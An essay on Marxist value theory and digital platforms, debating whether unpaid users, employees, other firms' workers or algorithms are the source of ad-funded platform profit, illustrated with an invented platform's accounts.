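# Theories of value on digital platforms: users, algorithms and machines as sources of value

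## Marx's account of value and the puzzle of the free platform

A digital platform, such as Facebook, YouTube or the Chinese network Weibo, is a website or app on which a company lets people meet, post, search or trade. Many charge users nothing and earn their money from advertisers, who pay to reach those users. The business can grow very large with few employees. Tonak (2020), in *Does the digital sector produce surplus value?*, reports that Facebook had 56,653 employees in September 2020 and 2.74 billion monthly users a month later, or about 48,000 users for every employee. Investors priced the company at $104 billion when it first sold shares in 2012, and at about $720 billion in August 2020.

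A theory of value explains what gives goods their worth in exchange and what determines the amount. In the theory of Karl Marx (1818–1883), only human labour creates value. Platforms are an awkward case for this view because unpaid users carry out most of the activity on them, and software carries out much of the rest. Fuchs and Fisher, in *Value and Labour in the Digital Age*, accept that Marxists who keep labour as the only source of value have to show where the labour is. Scholars of media and political economy have argued about this for well over a decade. Sørensen, in *Value and Productive Labour in the Era of Digital Technologies*, traces the "digital labour debate" to a 2012 exchange between the media theorist Christian Fuchs and two critics, Adam Arvidsson and Elanor Colleoni.

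### Marx's categories

Marx starts from the commodity, a useful thing that someone produces for exchange. In *The Two Factors of a Commodity*, which opens the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he separates its use-value from its value. Use-value is a thing's usefulness, such as a coat's warmth, whatever its price. He infers value from exchange. If a quarter of corn trades for some quantity of iron, he argues, the two must contain equal amounts of something they have in common. This common element cannot be a natural property such as weight, because natural properties matter only to a thing's use, which exchange disregards. The only property left is that both are products of labour. Since the market equates a tailor's work with a weaver's despite their differences, this labour is abstract labour, meaning labour considered apart from its particular kind.

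This is a brief argument for such a large conclusion. Corn and iron have other things in common, such as being wanted and scarce, so it is fair to ask why labour should be the only candidate left. Several rival accounts of platform profit start by rejecting this step, but we can grant it for the sake of argument.

The value of a commodity is then the socially necessary labour time it represents, meaning the time needed to make it with normal skill, effort and technology. Without this qualification, a lazy weaver's cloth would have more value than a quick one's. Marx's example is the power-loom, which roughly halved the time needed to weave yarn into cloth. Hand-loom weavers still took as long as before, but an hour of their work now counted as only half an hour of socially necessary labour, so their cloth lost half its value.

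Marx distinguishes value from both price and usefulness. Air and virgin soil are useful but have no value, because their usefulness does not come from labour. Marx quotes the seventeenth-century economist William Petty, who called labour the father of material wealth and the earth its mother. Something can therefore help to produce wealth without creating value. Much of the dispute about platforms is over whether users, algorithms or networks resemble the earth in this respect.

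In the eighth chapter of *Capital Volume One*, Marx divides an employer's spending into constant and variable capital. Constant capital is money spent on machines, materials and energy, which pass their value on to the product but add no new value. A machine that costs £1,000 and wears out in 1,000 days passes on £1 a day, however much it speeds up the work. Variable capital is money spent on wages, which buys the labour that adds new value. Suppose a spinner adds three shillings of value in six hours, and his daily wage is also three shillings. After six hours he has replaced his wage. If he works for twelve, he adds another three shillings, which the employer keeps. Marx calls this surplus value, the value workers add beyond the value of their wages. The employer has cheated nobody in this example, since he paid the going rate. The value of the product is c + v + s, where c is the constant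 capital used up, v is variable capital and s is surplus value.

For Marx, labour is productive if it produces surplus value for capital, regardless of how useful the work is. The same activity can therefore be productive or unproductive, depending on the relation in which someone performs it. In the sixteenth chapter of *Capital Volume One*, he gives the example of a schoolmaster, who is productive if his teaching enriches the proprietor of the school. It makes no difference that the proprietor put his money into a "teaching factory" rather than a sausage factory. In a manuscript in the *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864*, Marx writes that Milton, who wrote *Paradise Lost* as a silkworm makes silk, was unproductive, while a hack who writes to order for a publisher is productive.

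In the manuscript Marx writes that "Every productive worker is a wage labourer", which seems to exclude unpaid users, such as a person who posts holiday photographs. Yet in the chapter on the schoolmaster he also writes that a person labours productively by being "an organ of the collective labourer", his name for a combined workforce in which each member does part of the job. Fuchs relies on that passage. Marx was plainly thinking of people paid by an employer, so the passage gives some support to counting unpaid users as productive but does not settle the question. Marxists have never agreed on how important the distinction between productive and unproductive labour is. Gough, in *Marx's Theory of Productive and Unproductive Labour*, calls it one of the "most suspect legacies of classical political economy" before defending its importance.

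Circulation is the buying, selling and advertising of goods, as opposed to their production. In *Capital Volume II*, Marx compares this work to a step in burning coal. The solid coal must be broken up for there to be a fire, but breaking it up uses heat and supplies none. He imagines a selling agent who works ten hours and receives the equivalent of eight. The two unpaid hours save the employer money but create no value. Selling also creates no value when it is the whole business of a separate firm. This argument is directly relevant to platforms because their paying customers are advertisers. However, Marx allows that some work done while goods await sale, such as storing and preserving them, can add to their value.

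Rent is income from controlling access to something scarce, paid out of value created by others. Marx's example in *Capital Vol. III Part VI* is a waterfall. Most factories in a country run on steam, and a batch of goods that costs them £100 to make sells for £115. A few factories run on waterfalls and make the same batch for £90. They sell at the same price and so earn £25 instead of £15. The owner of the waterfall can charge £10 for its use, which leaves the manufacturer with the ordinary £15. Marx insists that the landowner did not create the £10. The extra profit would exist even if nobody owned the waterfall, and ownership only determines who receives it. If an invention cut the cost of steam production to £90, the rent would disappear even though the waterfall had not changed.

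### An invented platform

Real companies' accounts are complicated, so the following figures are for one year at an invented platform that earns all its revenue from advertising.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from advertisers | $1,000m |
| Wages | $300m |
| Servers and energy | $300m |
| Profit | $400m |
| Employees | 2,000, working 1,800 hours each |
| Unpaid users | 10 million, spending 200 hours each |

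The employees work 3.6 million hours in total, while users spend 2 billion hours on the platform, more than 550 times as many. The puzzle is where the $400m comes from.

If prices stand in for values, and the $300m for servers and energy is just what the year uses up, then in Marx's formula c is $300m, v is $300m and s is $400m. The servers and energy pass on only their own $300m, so the other $700m is new value. If the employees created all of it, each hour of their work added about $194, of which they received about $83. That is not absurd, because Marx counts an hour of skilled labour as several hours of simple labour, and engineers are skilled.

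But the formula does little to explain where the value comes from, since $300m, $300m and $400m add up to $1,000m under any theory. Calling the $400m "surplus value produced here" already assumes an answer. If selling advertising belongs to circulation, then the employees created no value either, and the whole $1,000m comes from elsewhere in the economy. If the users are workers, then 10 million users helped the employees create the $700m.

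Tonak describes Facebook's product as a targetable audience, meaning access to people whom the company has sorted by their likely interests. He says employees first build the pages, users fill them with content, and the company then groups this material and packages the audience for sale.

Some of what users supply is creative, such as photographs, jokes and reviews. Much more of it is a record of ordinary behaviour, such as what each person looked at, for how long, and what they clicked on next. Users also supply links to one another. No user can make a link alone, and a list of friends is worth consulting only if many other users keep one. User activity, meaning everything people do on a platform without pay, includes all three.

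The employees write code, sell advertising, keep the service running and steer the users. Sørensen quotes Armin Beverungen and colleagues, who describe the Facebook staff who developed the "Like" button as in effect managers, because they guided users towards behaviour that yields marketable data. Past employees wrote the ranking software that selects which posts and advertisements each person sees, and present employees maintain it. All of this runs on hardware, which is itself the product of a long history of labour. Tonak mentions copper miners in Zambia who work with very basic tools, and makers of circuit boards in Malaysia who use hand-held soldering irons.

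Anyone who looks only at creative work will miss most of what people contribute to a platform. A user who posts nothing all year might still spend 200 hours looking at advertisements, leave a detailed record of her tastes, and give her friends one more reason to log in. Measured by creative output, she contributes nothing, and the same is true of the engineer who tuned the ranking software and the copper miner. Advertisers pay to reach probable buyers, and a few clicks on running shoes are better evidence that someone is likely to buy than a poem they posted.

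Mejias and Couldry (2019), in *Datafication*, argue that data do not exist in nature. A company has to persuade people to do on an app what they used to do elsewhere, such as chatting with friends or hailing a taxi, and then turn what they do there into things a computer can count. A click becomes an input only together with the apparatus that records it, which makes it hard to give each input its share of the revenue. The invented platform would lose its whole $1,000m if it lost any one of its users, its employees or its servers. By that test each of the three is responsible for all of the revenue, and their shares add up to $3,000m.

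### Cause, measure and claim

The trouble with the shares is a sign that three questions have been confused: the causal question of what contributes to the product, the measurement question of what counts as value and in what units, and the entitlement question of who has a claim to the proceeds. People in this debate often slide from one to the next. Marx objected to a slide of this kind in the *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his comments on a draft programme for the German workers' party. The draft's opening sentence moved from a causal claim, that labour is the source of wealth, to a claim about entitlement, that the proceeds belong "with equal right to all members of society". Marx replied that nature is just as much a source of use-values as labour is.

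There is little to dispute about what causes a platform's revenue. Posts, traces, links, employees, software and hardware all contribute. The company can test how much a change in any one of them matters, for example by altering the ranking software for some users and seeing how revenue changes.

If value means socially necessary labour time, no such experiment could show that the ranking software creates value, just as measuring the waterfall's flow could not show that the waterfall does. Showing that a platform's revenue bears little relation to hours worked does not refute Marx either, because by value he does not mean price. It may be a reason to want a different concept of value, but that concept would need its own defence.

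Marx's measure is hard to apply here, even for those who accept it. The $700m comes to $194 an hour when divided by the employees' hours alone, but 35 cents when divided evenly over the hours of employees and users combined. It is unclear which hours to count, and whether an engineer's hour should weigh the same as an hour of scrolling. It is also unclear what the *necessary* time for scrolling would be. A weaver who takes twice the normal time wastes half of it, but a platform usually benefits when its users stay twice as long, because it aims to raise engagement, the time and actions that it records.

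The owner of the waterfall had a legal claim to £10 that he did nothing to create. Users might likewise have a claim on the platform without having created any value. Mejias and Couldry describe legal critics who object to data collection because it threatens privacy and autonomy, and that objection would hold even if every user were, like Milton, unproductive in Marx's sense.

Exploitation is also distinct from the creation of value. Tonak holds that Facebook's users create value but are not exploited, since they do not sell their labour power. He classes them as petty commodity producers, people who work for themselves with their own means of production, and who in this case exchange their content for access. The position is consistent, but I doubt the comparison fits very well, since a user may own a phone but does not own the servers.

 

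Workers can also be exploited without producing value. Sørensen follows Tonak and the economist Anwar Shaikh in holding that capital exploits all its wage workers, including those, like the selling agent, who produce no value.

### The main answers

Fuchs answers that users are unpaid workers who, together with the employees, created the surplus value behind the $400m. Tonak and the political economist Edward Comor agree on little else about users, but both credit the surplus value to the platform's paid employees. Bruce Robinson and John Michael Roberts argue that it comes from the workers of other firms, and that the platform takes part of it as rent or a transfer. Jakob Rigi and Robert Prey deny that the information users create has any value, because copying it costs next to nothing.

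Autonomist Marxists, whose tradition began in Italy, hold that all of social life now produces value and that platforms collect rent on it. In value-form theory, labour counts as value-producing only when exchange validates its product. Sørensen concludes that user activity can qualify once the platform sells the advertising space that this activity helped to make. Arvidsson and Colleoni abandon labour time as the measure of value and look instead to emotional bonds, reputation and the financial markets. A more direct challenge to Marx is to allow that machines and algorithms create value themselves, as human labour does. The French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari wrote of machinic surplus value, which arises from connecting humans and machines rather than from human labour alone. Markelj and Bueno (2023) similarly argue in *Machinic agency and datafication* that companies appropriate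 the affective, technological and ecological sides of existence along with people's conscious effort.

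## Whether platform users are unpaid workers

The idea that platform users are unpaid workers began as a claim about television. In the 1970s, most Marxists who wrote about the mass media treated them as a source of ideology. The Canadian communications scholar Dallas Smythe (1977) instead argued in *Communications* that broadcasters who charge viewers nothing are selling the audience to advertisers. Advertisers pay for the attention of people of a known age, sex and income, and ratings firms such as A.C. Nielsen check that the broadcaster has delivered them. Smythe called the programmes a "free lunch", like the food that saloons once put out to attract drinkers.

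Smythe argued that media companies take the lead in producing the audience, which then works for the advertisers who buy it. Audience members learn which brands to want and spend their income accordingly, which completes the marketing. They also restore their own capacity to work while away from their jobs. Smythe concluded that "all non-sleeping time of most of the population is work time". Later critics held this sweeping claim against his successors, but the first replies dealt with other issues. Livant (1979), in *The Audience Commodity*, noted that much of Graham Murdock's response to Smythe defended Western European Marxism against the charge that it had neglected the subject.

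*Watching as Working* (Jhally and Livant, 2025), first published in 1986, argues that viewers work for the network rather than the advertiser, and that the network sells their watching time. In its example, the network pays $400,000 for a 24-minute episode of a half-hour comedy and sells the other six minutes as twelve spots at $100,000 each. Four spots cover the cost of the programme, which Jhally and Livant treat as the viewers' wage, so they call the time viewers spend on those four necessary watching-time. The time spent on the other eight is surplus watching-time, which brings in $800,000 of surplus value.

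The scheme also includes Marx's distinction between lengthening the working day and getting more out of each hour. If the network cuts the programme to 23 minutes, it can sell two more spots, and viewers watch ten surplus spots for every four necessary ones. It can also replace five half-minute spots at $100,000 each with ten quarter-minute spots at $60,000 each, and earn $600,000 instead of $500,000 from the same break.

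The parallel is ingenious, but the split between the four spots that cover costs and the eight surplus ones depends entirely on the network's prices and costs. A hotel that covers its costs with the first 40 of its 120 rooms has 80 surplus rooms in the same sense, and this does not make the rooms workers. Jhally and Livant also describe the network's income as a kind of rent paid out of industrial firms' profits, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that viewers create it. They admit that viewers sign no contract and that nobody can hold them to one. Almost 30% of viewers left the room or turned to something else during the advertisements. A factory worker who did this would soon lose her wage, but the viewer still gets to see the programme.

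The Italian theorist Tiziana Terranova applied the idea of unpaid work to the internet in 2000. Her examples of free labour include building websites, modifying software and taking part in mailing lists. She called such work "simultaneously voluntarily given and unwaged, enjoyed and exploited". Fuchs (2012) points out in *Dallas Smythe Today* that she did not connect free labour with Smythe's audience, and makes the connection himself.

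### Fuchs's argument

Television viewers mostly just watch. Platform users also write, upload and leave a record of what they do, and the platform uses the record to sort them for advertisers. From this Fuchs builds an argument that we can set out as follows:

1. Targeted advertising space is a commodity.
2. User activity helps to produce it.
3. Activity that helps to produce a commodity for capital is productive labour.
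4. Users receive no wage.
5. Therefore capital exploits users, and exploits them infinitely.

Fuchs divides production into two stages. The company first spends money on servers and wages, and its employees build a platform, which it offers for free. Users then spend time on the platform and produce data, which the company sells. Marx's rate of exploitation is surplus value divided by wages, or s/v. The phrase "infinitely exploited" means only that this ratio rises without limit as wages fall towards zero. For 2011, Fuchs uses Facebook's figure of 10.5 billion minutes of use a day, or about 64 billion hours a year, which is as much as 35 million full-time employees would work.

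### Advertising space and who makes it

Some critics reject the argument at the outset because they hold that advertising belongs to circulation and creates no value, whoever does it. Ursula Huws, a British researcher on labour, compares targeted advertising space to a billboard that its owner rents out. Sørensen replies that a firm may spend labour on making its space more attractive to advertisers and then sell the improved space at a profit, which looks like fairly ordinary production. This reply applies to the firm's employees but does not yet cover users. Users may resemble drivers passing the billboard, who make it worth renting but do not work on it.

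Bryan Parkhurst answers Rigi and Prey's argument from the negligible cost of copying by saying that the relevant cost is that of all the units together, not that of a single one. For advertising, a simpler answer is that nobody can copy a particular user's attention on a particular evening.

The Swedish media scholar Göran Bolin argues that viewers do not make the product that broadcasters sell. Television ratings were statistical estimates, so in his view "it is not the viewers who work, but rather the statisticians". He builds on Eileen Meehan, who argued that ratings firms manufacture the audience they claim to measure, because they prefer to count people likely to buy a lot. Fuchs replies that the ratings industry only sets a price on what the audience has produced. He adds that platforms no longer need to estimate, because they record what each user does.

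He is right about the technology, although platforms still employ analysts to interpret the records. But saying that the audience has already produced the value assumes what Bolin denies. Bolin is also right that being counted is not work. Forecasters could not sell forecasts without weather, but the weather does not work for them. Unlike the weather, though, viewers and users act on purpose, so Bolin would need to show that none of what they do is labour.

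### Whether productive labour needs a wage

The economist Michael Lebowitz called Smythe's approach only "Marxist-sounding". He reads Marx as saying that surplus value comes only from people who have sold their capacity to work, because only they earn a wage, and surplus value is what they produce beyond it. Fuchs calls this dogmatism. He cites Marx's remark about the collective labourer and points out that slaves and houseworkers have always worked for others without a wage. A theory in which capital exploits only wage workers would leave them out.

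Fuchs seems to be right that work can add value without being paid. David Hesmondhalgh, a British media scholar, and Huws both raise the case of unpaid work inside companies, such as internships. If a magazine has two researchers who do the same job and pays only one of them, it would be strange to say that only the paid one adds value. Bolaño, one of Fuchs's sharper critics, agrees in *Digitalisation and Labour* that the wage is not strictly necessary. But he argues that browsing a site or posting personal details on it is consumption, and that "consumption is not labour". On this view, users differ from unpaid interns because they are enjoying the company's service rather than doing its work.

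Fuchs replies to this too, arguing that someone who spends an hour on Facebook produces data that Facebook can sell, whereas someone drinking a can of Coke produces nothing for Coca-Cola. This shows that consumption can leave something saleable behind, but it does not settle whether leaving it behind is labour. A restaurant meal also leaves something saleable behind if a farmer buys the scraps for his pigs.

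Fuchs counts housework, care and education as value-creating, along with time on Google and YouTube, and concludes that "life has become a factory". Comor worries about extending the theory to unwaged activity and answers, in a line Sørensen quotes, that "If value-creating and exploitative relationships are everywhere, analytically they are nowhere."

Comor's objection is sound as it applies to the infinite rate of exploitation, though a broad concept of exploitation need not be empty. Gravity applies everywhere and still explains a good deal, but it varies in strength, and the infinite rate does not. A man who opens Facebook once a year and a woman who moderates a group there every evening both receive no wage, so their rate of exploitation is the same. It would also be the same on a very profitable platform and on one that barely makes a profit.

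Huws worries, more practically, that if everyone produces value all the time, nobody can identify "the point where workers have the power to challenge capital". Fuchs (2015), in *Against Divisiveness*, in effect answers this by imagining two strikes. A strike by Facebook's paid employees would stop improvements to the software, but the automated sale of advertisements would carry on. If its 1.19 billion monthly users went on strike, there would be no new data and nobody would see the advertisements. Fuchs takes this to show that users have power in the production process.

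Users on strike would have power over Facebook, but shoppers have the same power over a supermarket, and boycotting it does not make them its staff. Facebook would fail just as quickly if all its advertisers left, yet Fuchs does not think that advertisers create its value. The two strikes show only that the business depends on its users, which nobody disputes.

The thought experiment is more useful against Hesmondhalgh, who complained that Smythe's account underestimates struggle within capitalism, because the imagined strike is at least an action users could take. Fuchs had earlier answered Hesmondhalgh in *Dallas Smythe Today* that Smythe worked with unions and proposed a two-way television system, but this defends Smythe's politics rather than his theory.

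Fuchs also refuses to call anyone unproductive for a political reason: he regards the word as a slur. He recalls that Soviet national accounts classed education, culture and services as unproductive, and that the many women who worked in these fields earned less. Bolaño finds the complaint absurd. As a professor at a public university, he is unproductive in Marx's sense, but he does not think this makes his work less useful.

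### Access as a wage

Jhally and Livant treat the programme as the viewer's wage. By the same reasoning, access to a platform would be the user's wage. Bolin and Fuchs both reply that nobody can buy food with access. Unlike money, which buys almost anything, access to Facebook is good only for using Facebook. This is a reason not to call access a wage, but it doesn't follow that access is no compensation at all. A live-in servant who received only board and lodging would also have nothing to spend, but her employer would still bear a cost for her labour.

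Fuchs considers this possibility by treating all of Facebook's costs in 2011, $1.955 billion, as payment in kind to users. The company's profit that year was $1.756 billion. He calculates a rate of exploitation of 111.3%, but he has divided the costs by the profit. Dividing the profit by the costs gives 89.8%. If the costs do not count as pay, the rate is infinite, because users are paid nothing.

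Marx's comments on slavery do not support the infinite rate of exploitation. Fuchs writes that for Marx 100% of the slave's work is unpaid, but in the passage he quotes, Marx writes only that it *seems* to be unpaid. Part of the slave's day replaces the cost of keeping him alive, so his rate of exploitation is finite. Fuchs could answer that a platform, unlike a slave owner, does not feed its users, who live on wages or pensions from elsewhere. That is true and may be a fair complaint, but it concerns who pays for the users' upkeep, not how much value they create.

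### Counting the hours

If Fuchs's premises are all true, and a platform's users and employees together produce the value it sells, then the invented platform has $700m of value added to divide between the two groups.

| | Only employees produce value | All hours count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that produce value | 3.6m | 2,003.6m |
| Value added per hour | $194 | $0.35 |
| Value added by employees | $700m | $1.3m |
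| Value added by users | none | $698.7m |
| Wages of employees | $300m | $300m |

If only the employees produce value, the rate of surplus value is 400/300, or 133%, and the company exploits them in the ordinary way. If users' and employees' hours count equally, the employees receive nearly 240 times the value they add, and each user adds about $70 a year, of which $40 goes to the owners and $30 to the employees. This second result is awkward for Fuchs, who holds that capital exploits users and employees alike and calls on digital workers to unite, because on these figures nearly all of the employees' pay comes from value that users add.

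Fuchs did not make this calculation, and he would probably object that it confuses value with price. He makes that objection in *With or Without Marx?* (2012) to Arvidsson and Colleoni, who had calculated that Facebook's profit was only $0.70 per user a year. He argues that value is measured by the hours spent on production, and price by the money received from sales. In his view, exploitation takes place before anything is sold, so a low price per user proves nothing about it.

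Marx does separate value from price, but Fuchs himself mixes the two. In *Against Divisiveness*, Fuchs adds 98.8 billion user hours at Facebook in 2012 to 9.9 million employee hours. He estimates how many of the employees' hours were paid from wages as a share of revenue, which he puts at 11%. He arrives at 90,973 unpaid hours for every paid hour. The same method gives the invented platform 1,854 unpaid hours for every paid hour, although its surplus value is only 1.33 times its wages.

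The discrepancy arises because Fuchs converts wages into hours as if each dollar represented only the employees' work. If user hours count too, each dollar of new value represents nearly three hours of work. The $300m in wages is then equivalent to 859 million hours and the $400m in profit to 1,145 million. The overall rate of exploitation is therefore still 133%, but users are now among the exploited.

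Fuchs also cites users' unpaid hours to explain why Facebook's profits are so high. His evidence is that wages, by his estimate, are only 11% of revenue. But this estimate leaves out $1.57 billion of "share-based compensation", which he treats as a payment to shareholders. In company accounts, the term means pay that staff receive in shares. Including it raises wages to about 42% of revenue, which leaves much less for users' unpaid hours to explain.

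A better reply would be that the employees' labour is skilled and so counts for more. But for the invented platform's employees to add just as much value as they receive, each of their hours would have to count as about 417 hours of scrolling, which is hard to justify by the cost of training an engineer. They would also add as much as they receive if all labour counted equally but only 29 minutes of each user's 200 hours were labour. This seems less strange, but anyone who argued it would have to explain what users are doing for the other 199 and a half hours.

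### Value-form theory

So far the arithmetic has assumed that hours of work carry value before anyone sells the result. *Capital* contains support for this. In a sentence that Fuchs and Fisher quote, Marx describes labour as an expenditure of human labour-power "in the physiological sense" and says that this expenditure forms value. Taken literally, this means that the effort itself creates value, before any sale.

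Value-form theorists such as Michael Heinrich and Frederick Harry Pitts read Marx as saying that nobody ever performs abstract labour. People weave, bake or write code, and these activities become equivalent when their products are exchanged for money. A baker learns how much of a morning's work counted towards value only by selling the loaves. Pitts writes that "abstract labour has no concrete existence". If they are right, the impossibility of measuring the value of an hour online by timing it is not specific to platforms, because the same was true of an hour in a cotton mill.

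But if hours do not matter until the moment of sale, value seems to be just whatever buyers will pay. Sørensen finds this tendency in some of Pitts's formulations and corrects it using the work of Isaak Rubin, a Soviet economist of the 1920s. Rubin argued that exchange shapes production from the start, because people who produce for the market organise their work around selling. Exchange confirms that the labour produced value, but the amount depends on the labour time normally needed to make the product.

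This leads to a narrower claim about platform users than Fuchs's. Their activity produces value only where its result is sold as a commodity. Cooking supper for the family and chatting on a forum without advertising therefore produce no value. Sørensen borrows an example from Alexis Moraitis and Jack Copley. A cashier employed directly by a supermarket is unproductive because her work belongs to circulation. If an agency hires her out to the supermarket, her work becomes the agency's commodity, and she becomes productive even though she does the same job. Scrolling might likewise become productive when a platform begins to sell advertising space that depends on it.

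This version answers Comor's objection, since it no longer places value creation everywhere. It also avoids the awkward result about employees, because on Sørensen's view nobody can calculate values independently of prices, and there is no fact about the value of a user's hour to miscalculate. But that makes the theory much less informative about profit. If users are productive, they may account for most of the platform's $400m or almost none of it, and Sørensen gives us no way to tell.

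The sale is not enough on its own either, since the owner of Marx's waterfall charges for its use without turning falling water into labour. The cashier is a persuasive example because nobody doubts that she is working, whichever firm employs her. But whether users are working is the point in dispute, and Sørensen concedes in a note that labour may not be the right word for what they do.

### Involuntary traces

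Users do not set out to produce much of the data that platforms record. A phone reports its location while its owner is asleep. When a user stops scrolling at a picture of a dog, the ranking software records an interest in dogs. In the same passage on the two sides of labour, Marx held that useful labour has "a definite aim". The phone's owner has no aim while asleep, and the user who stops scrolling aims to look at the dog, not to produce data.

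In reply, defenders of the view that users are workers can cite Mark Andrejevic, a media scholar on whom Fuchs draws, who describes being watched as a kind of work. Sørensen adds that companies manage their users so that ordinary behaviour produces data they can sell, as Facebook did with the "Like" button. Besides, a worker on an assembly line may not know or care what her part is for.

This argument has some merit, but the assembly worker has a task, and someone will complain if she does it badly. A person whose location is recorded while she sleeps has no task to perform. The company's design explains how the data came to exist, but it does not follow that the person who left the data was working, just as passers-by filmed by a hidden camera are not working by being filmed.

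Fuchs describes user activity as outsourcing, because platforms would spend more on wages if paid staff had to produce the content instead. This description fits Facebook's request that users translate the site into other languages for free well, since translation is a job that people do for money. It does not fit a user's pause over a picture of a dog. Companies never employed staff to look at pictures on a customer's behalf, and a record of where staff paused would be worthless to an advertiser who wants to know about the customer.

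Only some user activity is therefore labour. Translating a site or moderating a busy group is work by any ordinary standard, sleeping beside a phone is not, and posting holiday photographs falls somewhere between. If only the clear cases count, most of the invented platform's 2 billion user hours are excluded, but the remainder could still exceed the employees' 3.6 million hours. For example, if one user in a hundred spends 50 hours a year on clear cases of work, they contribute 5 million hours in total. Fuchs's claim that the platform runs on unpaid labour would then be a fair description of these 100,000 people, but not of the other 9.9 million.

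## Whether platform profit is rent or other firms' surplus value

If most user activity is not labour, then on Marx's measure the invented platform's $400m must come either from its own employees or from workers in other industries. Robinson argues in *With a Different Marx* that it comes from workers in other industries. In 2012 Google earned 95% of its revenue from advertising and Facebook 85%, and he holds that this money was already surplus value when the platforms received it.

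### Advertising as a cost of selling

Robinson starts from Marx's view that selling creates no value. But a manufacturer that sells faster can begin its next round of production sooner, so it will give up part of its surplus value to a merchant who sells on its behalf. Robinson argues that a platform does much the same for advertisers, charging them for faster and surer sales. John Michael Roberts takes a similar position, as do Paško Bilić and his co-authors, whom Sørensen quotes as writing that the advertising model's value is "a deduction from the value of the advertised product".

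On the invented platform, this makes the whole $1,000m a deduction from the advertisers' surplus value, not just the $400m of profit. The employees receive $300m for work that adds no value. The servers and energy cost another $300m. Workers elsewhere created that value, but the platform uses it up in selling, so the advertisers' surplus value has to replace it too.

This explains advertising prices better than Fuchs's theory does. Google's AdWords program matches advertisements to search terms, sets no minimum budget and charges by the click, which lowers the cost of finding buyers. Suppose a plumber spends $15 on leaflets to win one customer. He will pay a platform up to $15 for the same result, however many hours its users spent online. The platform can therefore earn more from a minute spent searching for a plumber than from an evening of chat.

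Robinson accepts that users contribute something. Platforms acquire rights to users' posts through the terms of service, and he compares this to early capitalists seizing the wealth of independent producers. He judges that the profit from this content is small compared with the profit from advertising. But he says the content attracts the people who see the advertisements, so the two are hard to separate.

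The argument's main weakness is that it relies so heavily on where the money comes from. Advertisers do pay out of surplus value, but it doesn't follow that the platform creates none. In Marx's scheme, a shop also pays for its cash registers out of surplus value, because it uses them only for selling, yet the factory workers who make them create value. Robinson therefore needs the further premise that the platform does part of the advertisers' selling for them rather than making something they use to sell.

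To see how much depends on this premise, suppose the advertisers' own workers create $3,000m of surplus value a year, and the advertisers' only selling cost is the platform's $1,000m.

| | Platform does part of the selling | Platform makes a product used in selling |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus value from advertisers' workers | $3,000m | $3,000m |
| Surplus value from platform's employees | none | $400m |
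| Cost of selling | $600m | $1,000m |
| Profit left over | $2,400m | $2,400m |

The cost of selling consists of the platform's wages, servers and energy in the first case, and the full price of the advertising space in the second. Every firm's accounts would look the same in both cases, with the advertisers keeping $2,000m and the platform keeping $400m.

### Billboards and cashiers

In *The Underpinnings of Class in the Digital Age*, Huws distinguishes three ways for a capitalist to make a profit: rent, trade and the production of commodities. She classes advertisers' payments to social media and search companies as rent, and uses a comparison with a billboard to make the point.

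The comparison is helpful because a billboard's price can include rent as well as costs and an ordinary profit. Two identical billboards, one at a busy junction and one on a farm track, cost the same to build and maintain, but the one at the junction earns more. If the one on the track just covers its costs and an ordinary profit, the difference in their earnings is rent in Marx's sense. As with the waterfall, this rent comes from a position that competitors cannot reproduce.

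By this reasoning, at most $400m of the invented platform's $1,000m can be rent, because the company spends $600m on running the service. The rent is less than that if the owners would have earned an ordinary profit on their investment anyway. Huws and Robinson are therefore making different claims. A supermarket in a competitive market, for example, makes its profit from a deduction from its suppliers' surplus value, but it collects no rent.

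Moraitis and Copley, in *Productive and unproductive labour and social form*, define productive labour by its relation to the commodity. In their example, a supermarket cashier becomes productive once an agency sells her work to the supermarket. If this is right, a platform's employees should be productive too, since the platform sells the results of their work to advertisers, and this is a problem for Robinson. Robinson can reply that handing the work of selling to a specialist firm does not change what the work does, which is the view Marx took of merchants.

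Both rules have awkward consequences. If Moraitis and Copley are right, a supermarket chain could increase the amount of value in the economy by moving its cashiers to an agency, even though they would do the same work. Marx accepted something similar when he said that a schoolmaster becomes productive by working for a proprietor. But the schoolmaster's move brings a capitalist a new profit, whereas the supermarket was already profiting from its cashiers.

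Robinson's rule depends on what each employee's work is for, which is often unclear on a platform. The people who run the advertising auction are selling. An engineer who keeps the messaging service running provides something useful to users, but the company gives that service away to attract an audience. Marx's remarks on merchants support Robinson about the auction staff but do not settle the engineer's case. Robinson sets the platforms' direct employees aside as a small group.

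### Employees as the source of profit

Tonak grants that some firms depend on surplus value transferred from other industries. His example is the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which he says receives it through brokerage fees. But he argues that Facebook is different, because most of its employees make a product, the targetable audience. (He excludes supervisors and managers, whom he considers unproductive in any industry.) He thinks the surplus value these employees create is the main source of Facebook's profit and also pays the wages of the unproductive staff. In his view, the product need not be tangible, since a singer can produce surplus value by giving a concert.

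This is a good answer to the view that value requires a physical object, but Robinson does not hold that view. Brokers also work for wages, use computers and provide something that clients pay for. If their work creates no value because it only helps clients to trade, Tonak needs to explain why helping an advertiser to find a buyer is different.

His treatment of users raises another difficulty. He holds that they exchange their content for access, and that the content becomes one of Facebook's means of production, like a diamond set in a gold ring. In Marx, means of production pass on only the value they already have. If the invented platform gives its users access worth $100m in return for content worth $100m, the exchange adds nothing to its profit, and all $400m can come from the employees. But if the content is worth $300m, the platform gains $200m at the users' expense. That would be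 a profit on transfers, the kind Tonak finds at Goldman Sachs. He cannot credit the employees with the whole $400m until he shows that the exchange is equal.

### Information that costs almost nothing to copy

Jakob Rigi and Robert Prey, and separately Rodrigo Teixeira and Tomás Rotta, argue that digital information has no value, whether or not anyone uses it for advertising. They base this on a remark in the third volume of *Capital* that a commodity's value depends on the labour time needed to reproduce it now, not the time originally spent producing it. If a new machine halves the time needed to make a shirt, shirts already in the warehouse lose value too.

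Rigi considers software that takes 100 hours to write and five minutes to copy. He concludes that a copy's value is five minutes of labour, which he treats as zero. The copy has a price only because intellectual property law stops other people from copying it, so the owner's income is a rent, like a landlord's. Since that rent comes out of surplus value made elsewhere, Rigi argues that rich countries with large information industries draw on the labour of poorer ones.

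Parkhurst, in *Digital Information and Value*, points out that five minutes of labour per copy adds up. If an hour of labour creates $20 of value, making a million copies adds about $1.7m. To strengthen Rigi's case, he then supposes that copying takes no time at all. The 100 hours of writing are now spread over a million copies, so each copy represents about a third of a second, but the total is still 100 hours. Similarly, each extra listener at a concert lowers the value of one person's evening, but the musicians do the same work whether the hall is full or half empty.

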